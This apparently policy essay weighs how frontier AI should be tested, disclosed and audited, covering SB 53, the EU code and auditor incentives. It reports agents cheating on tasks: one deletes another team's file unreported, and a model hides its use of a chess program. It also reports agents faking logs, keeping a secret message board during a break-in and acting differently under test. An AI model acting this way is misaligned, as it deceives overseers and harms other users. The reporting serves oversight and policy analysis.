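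Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous skills, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour. For example, a chatbot that has learned the right answers to 500 published questions about delusions might still fail on a new one.

Test designers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file so that developers can find the files and delete them from their training data. The European code mentions this method, but it fails if somebody copies the questions without the string. Designers can also write new questions regularly, as Chinese companies must do for their question banks. Testers can compare a model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty, since a large gap suggests that the model was trained on the old ones.

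Keeping the questions secret works better, and Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than they would in real use.

### The same 25 scenarios for every model

Developers mostly choose their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. If one company reports that its agent cheats in 2% of runs and another reports 10%, the second company may have used harder tests. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, avoids this problem by putting 20 models through the same scenarios.

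*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

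| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A regulator can learn two things from this that separate company reports wouldn't show. Low rates are achievable, so a developer whose agent cheats half the time can't say the problem is unavoidable. Models from the same company can also differ widely. A rule based on a company's general reputation would treat Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash alike, although one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other.

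Small differences in the table mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. Averages can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but its cheating would be a serious problem for a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

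The ranking of models also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Employers and regulators therefore cannot conclude from a single score that a model is safe.

Testers and developers can also disagree about what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a file explaining that the model's own ability meant its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra played five games with this file, never used the program, and lost all five. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate of program use as high as 45%, but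 even that would be a large fall from 100%. Some measured cheating may therefore come from vague instructions. But vague instructions are common in ordinary work, so a test that removed them all would miss part of the risk.

Cheating is also difficult to count. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, since a model that exploits one gets credit for an ability it may not have. Human reviewers and AI graders can both miss such cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to a well-known set of programming tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

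### Whether the science is too young for a mandate

Opponents of compulsory testing can cite much of this evidence. If experts still disagree about whether their benchmarks measure the right thing, a law is more likely to lock in a bad test, and a pass is more likely to give the public false confidence. These are strong arguments against writing a particular benchmark and pass mark into a statute.

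These objections are much weaker against a law that regulates how developers test, because such a law doesn't depend on one benchmark being right. It can require developers to name the harms they considered, explain how their tasks relate to those harms, set thresholds in advance, and report the number of runs and the uncertainty. The European code works roughly this way, requiring methods that are at least state of the art and recognising other approaches that achieve equal or better safety. Ziosi describes how California's frontier law also lets companies design their own risk management, while giving public bodies a role in checking their claims.

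Reporting requirements would also help improve the science of testing. Reviewers can't judge whether a test is valid if the developer doesn't reveal how it scored the answers or how hard it tried to get the model to show the ability being tested. Regulators would need this information to use the checklist in *Measuring what Matters*.

The weakness of a method rule is that two careful companies can follow it and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two developers each have a model that breaks into 55% of the servers in the hospital test. One set its threshold at 40% and holds its model back, while the other set its threshold at 70% and releases its model. Both wrote scenarios, tried hard to draw out the ability and reported everything. The less cautious company gets the customers, and an official has no obvious grounds under the method rule to object.

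An agency could reveal such differences by requiring every frontier developer to run the same 25 or 50 scenarios in addition to its own tests, and could replace some of the scenarios every few months. Because the science is young, the agency should at first use the results to decide which models to examine more closely, not to pass or fail them. A cheating rate of 62.8% is a good reason to ask a developer for an explanation, even if nobody can yet say whether the acceptable rate is 1% or 5%.

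## Deciding what must be published

Lawmakers have to decide who can see a developer's test results. A law can require the developer to publish them, give them to a regulator alone, or give them to researchers approved by an official body. One such result is that the model from the previous section broke into 16 of 50 test servers (32%), when its developer should have added stronger safeguards at 30%.

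| Audience | What it can do with the result | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Hospitals can prepare for attacks, customers can compare models, and journalists can check whether the developer kept its promises | Demand more information, or see details that are too dangerous to publish |
| A regulator | Ask for the test logs, compare results from several developers and act on them | Draw on outside experts who haven't seen the results |
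| Approved researchers | Look for mistakes in the test and repeat parts of it | Order the developer to change anything |

If a regulator keeps the results to itself and misreads them, nobody outside can point out the mistake. Approved researchers could do so if they were given access to the results, but lawmakers have rarely used this option for AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by letting vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms. Choosing the researchers is the difficult part, because if developers can veto applicants, they will probably reject their sharpest critics.

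A law can also combine the three. The developer could publish the 32% and a description of the test, show approved researchers the logs, and give the regulator everything.

### Three state laws and a confidential European report

Three states' frontier AI laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none sets a pass mark for models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

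METR (2026) compares the state laws with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, with more detail | Public | Goes to the AI Office |
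| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, with a redacted report for the public | No annual audit of compliance |

Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outsiders and protects its model's weights from theft. When it releases a new or substantially updated model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can use their system cards for this report.

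Large developers must also send California's emergency office, Cal OES, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. METR notes that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. A reader would learn that the developer had run the 50-server test it promised, but not whether 50 servers were enough.

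*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach also places little burden on careful companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, and finds that the modest bills, which mirror what the industry already does, became law while the most demanding ones failed.

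The drawback is that a developer can comply easily by promising little. A commitment such as "We test for serious cyber risks before release" is almost impossible to break, while "We give the model five attempts at each of 50 servers and add safeguards at 30%" is easy to check. Ziosi lists the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

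The European report contains much more. Before selling a model with systemic risk in the EU, a developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a description of the model's architecture and abilities, explain how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. An official who reads this can challenge the reasoning, which is hard to do with a summary. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so Europeans could end up with less information than Californians, although they can read the Californian documents online.

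Whether the confidential report is worth more than the public one depends on the AI Office's staff. If ten developers each sent in three 200-page reports a year, the office would receive 6,000 pages, not counting any test logs. Two specialists could read all those pages but would struggle to check them.

### SB 53's first year

The first alleged breach came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards for such a model, against dangers such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the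 model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't.

OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

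Public disclosure worked to some extent in this dispute. An outside group compared two published documents, the framework and the system card, and raised a specific complaint within days of the release. But OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, and vague wording gave it a defence. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. A state could treat frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

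The law did less well with the summer's break-ins. In August, an official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury.
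- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

Nobody was hurt, so the attack could have counted under SB 53 only as deception. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which was some evidence of that. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and otherwise counts it only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking rather than their honesty, so a stricter official might have decided that the exclusion didn't apply. Even then, it would have been hard to show that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater.

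The EU's code has a much lower threshold. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is injured. California could copy this, but its emergency office would then need enough staff to sort the important reports from the trivial ones. If 20 developers each reported three minor break-ins a month, the office would receive 720 reports a year.

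California's officials learned more through the attorney general's ordinary powers. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, broke its own internal policies, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations, but if the number is right, the state did not learn of dozens of relevant events through SB 53.

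It is also hard to tell whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, based its advice on the maxim "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify anything, so the state has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

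The emergency office will publish its first annual report on incidents in 2027. It will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) points out in CalMatters, a news site. That protects companies that report honestly, but it prevents customers from avoiding a dangerous model. The state may also receive fewer reports in future, because the California Legislature allowed the office to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California.

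OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thinks the change could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the monitoring, but also that its protections may be needed. SB 53's revenue threshold would address much of the concern about smaller competitors if the state also applied it to the monitoring requirement.

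### What a useful test report contains

A developer can comply with a duty to publish "results" by writing that it tested a model and found the risk acceptable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more demanding standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It began as a checklist of shortcomings seen in developers' reports and was revised with advice from outside reviewers. It is meant to require only details that developers could realistically provide.

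The standard covers what a test measures, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the ability, how the model and human experts performed, and how the developer reached its conclusion. The same questions apply to the hospital hacking test.

| Part of the report | Uninformative version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Cyber risk" | Whether a person with basic skills could break into a hospital's network |
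| Test | "Internal hacking tasks" | 50 isolated servers with known flaws, and one example described in full |
| Elicitation | "Best efforts" | A version without safeguards, an attacker's tools and five attempts per server |
| Result | "Moderate performance" | 16 of 50 servers, or 32%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 47% |
| Comparison | None | How many of the servers professional testers broke into, with the same time and tools |
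| Conclusion | "Risk acceptable" | The 30% threshold, when the developer set it, and why it did or didn't add safeguards |

The interval makes a practical difference here. The model is just over the threshold, but its true rate could easily be 25% or 40%.

STREAM gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. If a report satisfies 12 of 20 criteria and partly satisfies another 4, it gets 14 points, or 70%. A report with that score might describe the test perfectly but leave out the threshold, so a reader couldn't tell whether the result was good or bad. A regulator should therefore make a few criteria compulsory instead of setting a minimum score.

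*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the STREAM standard with three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had gaps, particularly in giving examples of the test material and listing the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out the ability. The cards predate STREAM and the models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to current practice. But each card included useful details that the others lacked, which suggests that at least some of the omissions were choices.

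A report of this kind would have made the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to settle. OpenAI published its conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If it had also stated beforehand what result on its substitute tests would have led it to conclude the opposite, the Midas Project could have compared the actual result with that threshold.

A report can satisfy every criterion and still describe a weak test, such as one in which the developer tried three easy servers, once each. Readers would at least see that the test was weak, and a regulator could ask for a better one.

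### What developers may black out

Publishing some details would help attackers. If the report on the hospital test included the prompts that got round the model's safeguards, criminals could copy those prompts. California law allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

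Most of what an outsider needs to judge a test is of little use to an attacker. An attacker can't learn how to break into anything from the number of servers and attempts, the threshold or the score. Criminals could learn from a high score that the model is worth trying, but they can also find that out by using it. The dangerous details are mostly specific technical information, such as a working prompt, an unrepaired flaw in real software, or a step in making a weapon.

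Some dangerous test details can become harmless with time. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A regulator could apply the same practice to system cards. If testers found 20 prompts that defeated the safeguards and the developer blocked 17 of them before release, the developer could publish those 17 after three months and keep the other three confidential until it had blocked them too. The delay would also give competitors time to protect their own models. A delay wouldn't work for models with openly released weights, because people would still have the unrepaired copies, or for dangerous biological recipes, which would stay dangerous however long the developer waited.

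Developers may also redact information that is merely embarrassing, and they could cite "public safety" to withhold almost any bad result. Readers can't tell whether a redaction is justified without seeing the original text, so someone has to check it. An official could review a random sample instead of every redaction. If 20 of a company's 100 redactions were unjustified, reviewing 10 at random would reveal at least one of them about 90% of the time. The agency could then order a full review at the company's expense.

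Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold training methods than to withhold test results. A competitor could save months by copying an unusual way of cleaning data, but it would gain little from learning that another company's model broke into 16 servers in a test. The strongest commercial argument for hiding a result is that customers might go elsewhere if they saw it, but helping customers make that choice is also one of the reasons to publish it.

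### *xAI v. Bonta*

American courts may limit what any of these laws can require. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's training data law took effect, xAI sued to block its enforcement. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under three parts of the US Constitution.

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. A secret loses its value once it is public, so xAI argues that forcing it to describe its datasets destroys its property. The free-speech claim is that the First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The vagueness claim is that the law doesn't make clear what a company must disclose, which would violate the right to due process. This claim has some basis, because AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" without specifying how much detail it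 must include.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 because the company had not shown that it was likely to win. On trade secrets, he found its arguments too general. It had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from its competitors' in a way that would make them valuable secrets. On free speech, he applied an intermediate test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without restricting speech more than it needs to.

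xAI wants the appeal court to apply "strict scrutiny" instead, which would require California to show that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive this.

xAI filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Knight Institute's *Appellee's Response* (2026) dates California's reply to 15 July. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group, adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. That is a good answer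 to the claim that the law is a heavy burden. It proves less about laws that demand more, since companies have complied with AB 2013 by publishing very little.

If xAI won on vagueness, the damage would be limited, because legislators could write a clearer law with a standard form. If it won on trade secrets, legislators could add a right to redact, which SB 53 has and AB 2013 lacks. A ruling that strict scrutiny applies would be much more serious. Transformer reports that such a ruling could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including many unrelated to AI.

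Compulsory test reports could be even more open to legal challenge than training data summaries. Courts usually give governments more freedom to require companies to state facts, such as whether a dataset contains licensed books, than to require opinions. A test report might have to say whether the remaining risk of a cyberattack is acceptable, which is partly an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a Californian rule that made online companies assess whether their services could harm children. The court objected that the rule forced companies to give opinions about those harms. The assessments were for officials, not the public, so keeping a report confidential doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

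Lawmakers can reduce the risk by asking for facts. A requirement to "report the number of servers the model broke into, the number of attempts and your threshold" is easier to defend in court than a requirement to "explain why your model is safe", and the answers are more useful to the reader.

Even if California won, it would still have to justify each new disclosure duty under the intermediate test. The decision would probably influence the federal courts that cover New York and Illinois, but it would not bind them.

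### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The most famous evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurant hygiene grades. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and customers paid more attention to hygiene.

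Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and no longer found the effect. Southern California had experienced the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced. Suppose a county normally has 1,000 admissions a year. An outbreak raises the number to 1,250, the county introduces grades, and the number returns to 1,000. Admissions have fallen by 20%, but they would have fallen without the grades. The researchers confirmed the problem by finding a similar fall in other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading.

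The reanalysis removes the best evidence that hygiene grades prevent illness, though it doesn't prove the grades are useless. Restaurant grades should be an easy case for disclosure, because an official inspector awards them, anyone can understand them, and customers see them when choosing where to eat. A system card is a long, technical document on a website, written by the company selling the model. If hygiene grades don't reliably make food safer, system cards are unlikely to make AI safer by changing what ordinary customers buy.

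Disclosure could still work through readers who have more power than a diner looking at a restaurant's grade. A hospital group that spends $20 million a year on software can refuse to buy a model without a proper test report. An insurer can charge more, and a prosecutor can compare a company's promises with its conduct, as California is now doing with OpenAI. A law aimed at such readers should require precise technical reports rather than simple grades.

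Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which made the grade almost meaningless. An AI developer has more freedom than a restaurant because it chooses its own tests and thresholds. If it has to publish every result, it can avoid bad results by testing less or raising a threshold. A regulator can limit this by requiring certain tests and making developers explain any change to a threshold. SB 53 does part of this by requiring developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

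Researchers will find it harder to measure the effect of SB 53 than that of restaurant grades. Ho and his colleagues could compare Los Angeles with neighbouring counties that had different rules. The frontier laws cover the same few companies, which release the same models almost everywhere, so there is no similar group of unregulated developers for comparison. Incident counts will also be misleading, because a better reporting rule increases the number of known incidents. The state could get a somewhat better measure by giving each year's new models the same tests and checking whether the problems developers disclosed one year had become rarer by the next.

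## Deciding who does the testing

A developer that publishes a test report has usually run the test itself. In the hospital example, the model broke into 16 of 50 servers, just over the 30% threshold for stronger safeguards. If the developer decided that two of those break-ins were incomplete and didn't count, the score would fall to 28% and it could skip the stronger safeguards. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the decision to exclude them was honest.

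Lawmakers can give the testing to the developer, an auditor the developer hires, an accredited auditor that somebody else assigns or pays, or a government body.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but may repeat its own mistakes | None | Lowest, because it already has the equipment | Fastest, and can test during training |
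| An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Often specialised, but quality varies | Weak, because a harsh auditor may lose the client | A fee, which the developer can bargain down | Fairly fast |
| An accredited auditor that somebody else assigns or pays | Whatever the law requires | At least the minimum for accreditation | Stronger | A fee, plus the cost of assigning and checking auditors | Slower, especially if auditors are scarce |
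| A government body | By agreement or by law | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and attacks, but struggles to match company salaries | Independent of the developer, but not of politicians | Taxpayers usually pay | Depends on its staff |

Developers will always do most of the testing, since only they can test a model every week while they train it. The choice for regulators is who checks that work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. That slightly overstates the problem, because government bodies also test some models. But companies do select the assessors for most outside testing, including the audits that six developers promised the White House they would arrange by the end of December.

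### What each level of access reveals

An auditor of a hiring tool can calculate impact ratios from a list of applicants and decisions, without seeing the software. Frontier models are harder to judge from outside, and what a tester can conclude depends on how much access the developer gives.

| Access | What the tester can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product, as customers use it | That the product fails in certain ways | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous skill |
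| A version without safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether the model held back because it recognised the test |
| The model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations inside it | Whether there are signs of hidden behaviour | What those signs mean, because methods for reading them are immature |
| Training records and test logs | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and which results the developer left out | Whether the records are complete |
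| Staff, internal documents and records of computing power | Whether the company follows its own safety rules, even for models it never releases | Whether everyone is telling the truth |

Suppose the developer ran the hospital test four times with different tools, and the model broke into 22%, 26%, 32% and 38% of the servers. The developer publishes only the 26% result. A tester with the logs can see the other three results, but they are hidden from a tester who can only use the finished product. If the developer deleted some logs, the records of computing power may reveal the deletion. For example, if the surviving logs account for only 70% of the computing power used for testing, the tester can ask what the rest was for.

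METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows why records matter, since nobody could have discovered the agents' secret message board by typing questions into ChatGPT.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system.
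- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** would let the auditor take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now. Auditors therefore can't yet promise that a frontier developer hasn't hidden something serious, and a law that required this promise would lead to either no audits or dishonest ones.

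The scale would help a hospital or an insurer that reads only an audit's summary. Without it, "independently audited" could mean a week spent with the finished product or six months with the company's records. Under the proposal, auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how the company makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

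An audit can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and add a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that already test models or could sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but could also benefit if the proposal is adopted.

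### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

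But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors competed on price. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, though auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Measuring pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly chose about half, and made four changes for that half:

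- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

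The engineers also took measurements at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. In the worst example, from a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the typical distance between one plant's pollution and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely when it had evidence against them.

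Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without rechecks could make lying more profitable, and rechecks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. The new system also failed to reach plants that ignored the audit rule. About 30% of its plants submitted no report in either year, much as before.

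### Applying the lesson to AI

The Gujarat results probably apply quite well to hiring tools, although Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. New York City has many employers and an agreed formula for the impact ratio, and employers there choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. If 400 employers each paid $20,000 a year into a city fund and the city assigned the auditors, repeating a random 20% of the audits at the same price would cost another $1.6 million a year, or $4,000 per employer. An auditor who falsified five reports would have about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

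Gujarat had 42 factory audit firms in the first year of the trial, but fewer firms may be able to audit frontier models. If only three can, a developer can guess which auditors it will get and may offer all three other work.

Measurement is a bigger problem, because two honest testers can get very different scores for the same AI model. In the hospital example, better tools and more attempts raised the score from 12% to 32%. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat used the same standard methods, so a large gap between their readings suggested that somebody had cheated or been careless. If an agency paid AI auditors for matching the second team's score, they would learn to use the same routine method and stop looking for better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The agency could instead pay a bonus for finding serious problems that another team confirms.

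An audit of an AI model is easier to recheck than an audit of a factory's pollution in one respect, because the developer can save an exact copy of the model the auditor tested and another team can test that copy a month later. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, and its manager could choose to run the cleaning equipment only when an auditor is coming.

The trial also suggests that accreditation alone may not keep auditors honest. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve one client and threatened to expel those who lied, yet a large share of their reports were false. Regulators can use a list of approved auditors to identify who is qualified, but approval doesn't remove an auditor's fear of losing a client.

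Financial auditing has the same weakness. After American accounting scandals, a 2002 law put the auditors of public companies under a body that can investigate and fine them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contracts that would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They also say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

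### How governments test models now

The US government tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the center test versions of their models with few or no safeguards before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. This access is good for measuring what a model can do, but the government hasn't disclosed the details of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result.

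A task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) was to carry out the tests, which focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It brings in staff from agencies including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. A private auditor would find it hard to match their knowledge of how to make weapons, which testers need to judge how much a model helps someone make one.

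TRAINS hasn't revealed which benchmarks it uses. CAISI has published a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, using nine public benchmarks and one of its own. Outsiders can easily repeat tests that use public benchmarks, but the questions are more likely to be in a model's training data.

The centre has also started to use outside help. In October, the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. Scale also sells services to AI developers, so a government test can depend on a company with clients in the industry.

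The American centre is much weaker than its role suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the centre a legal basis and authorise funding. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

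The centre's independence is also in doubt. White House officials recently asked its staff to report informally to one of their offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That would worry any developer that has quarrelled with the president. In March, the White House banned Claude from military use after Anthropic tried to restrict its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the centre published a bad result for Claude, or a good one for a company on better terms with the White House, many people would suspect a political motive even if the test was fair.

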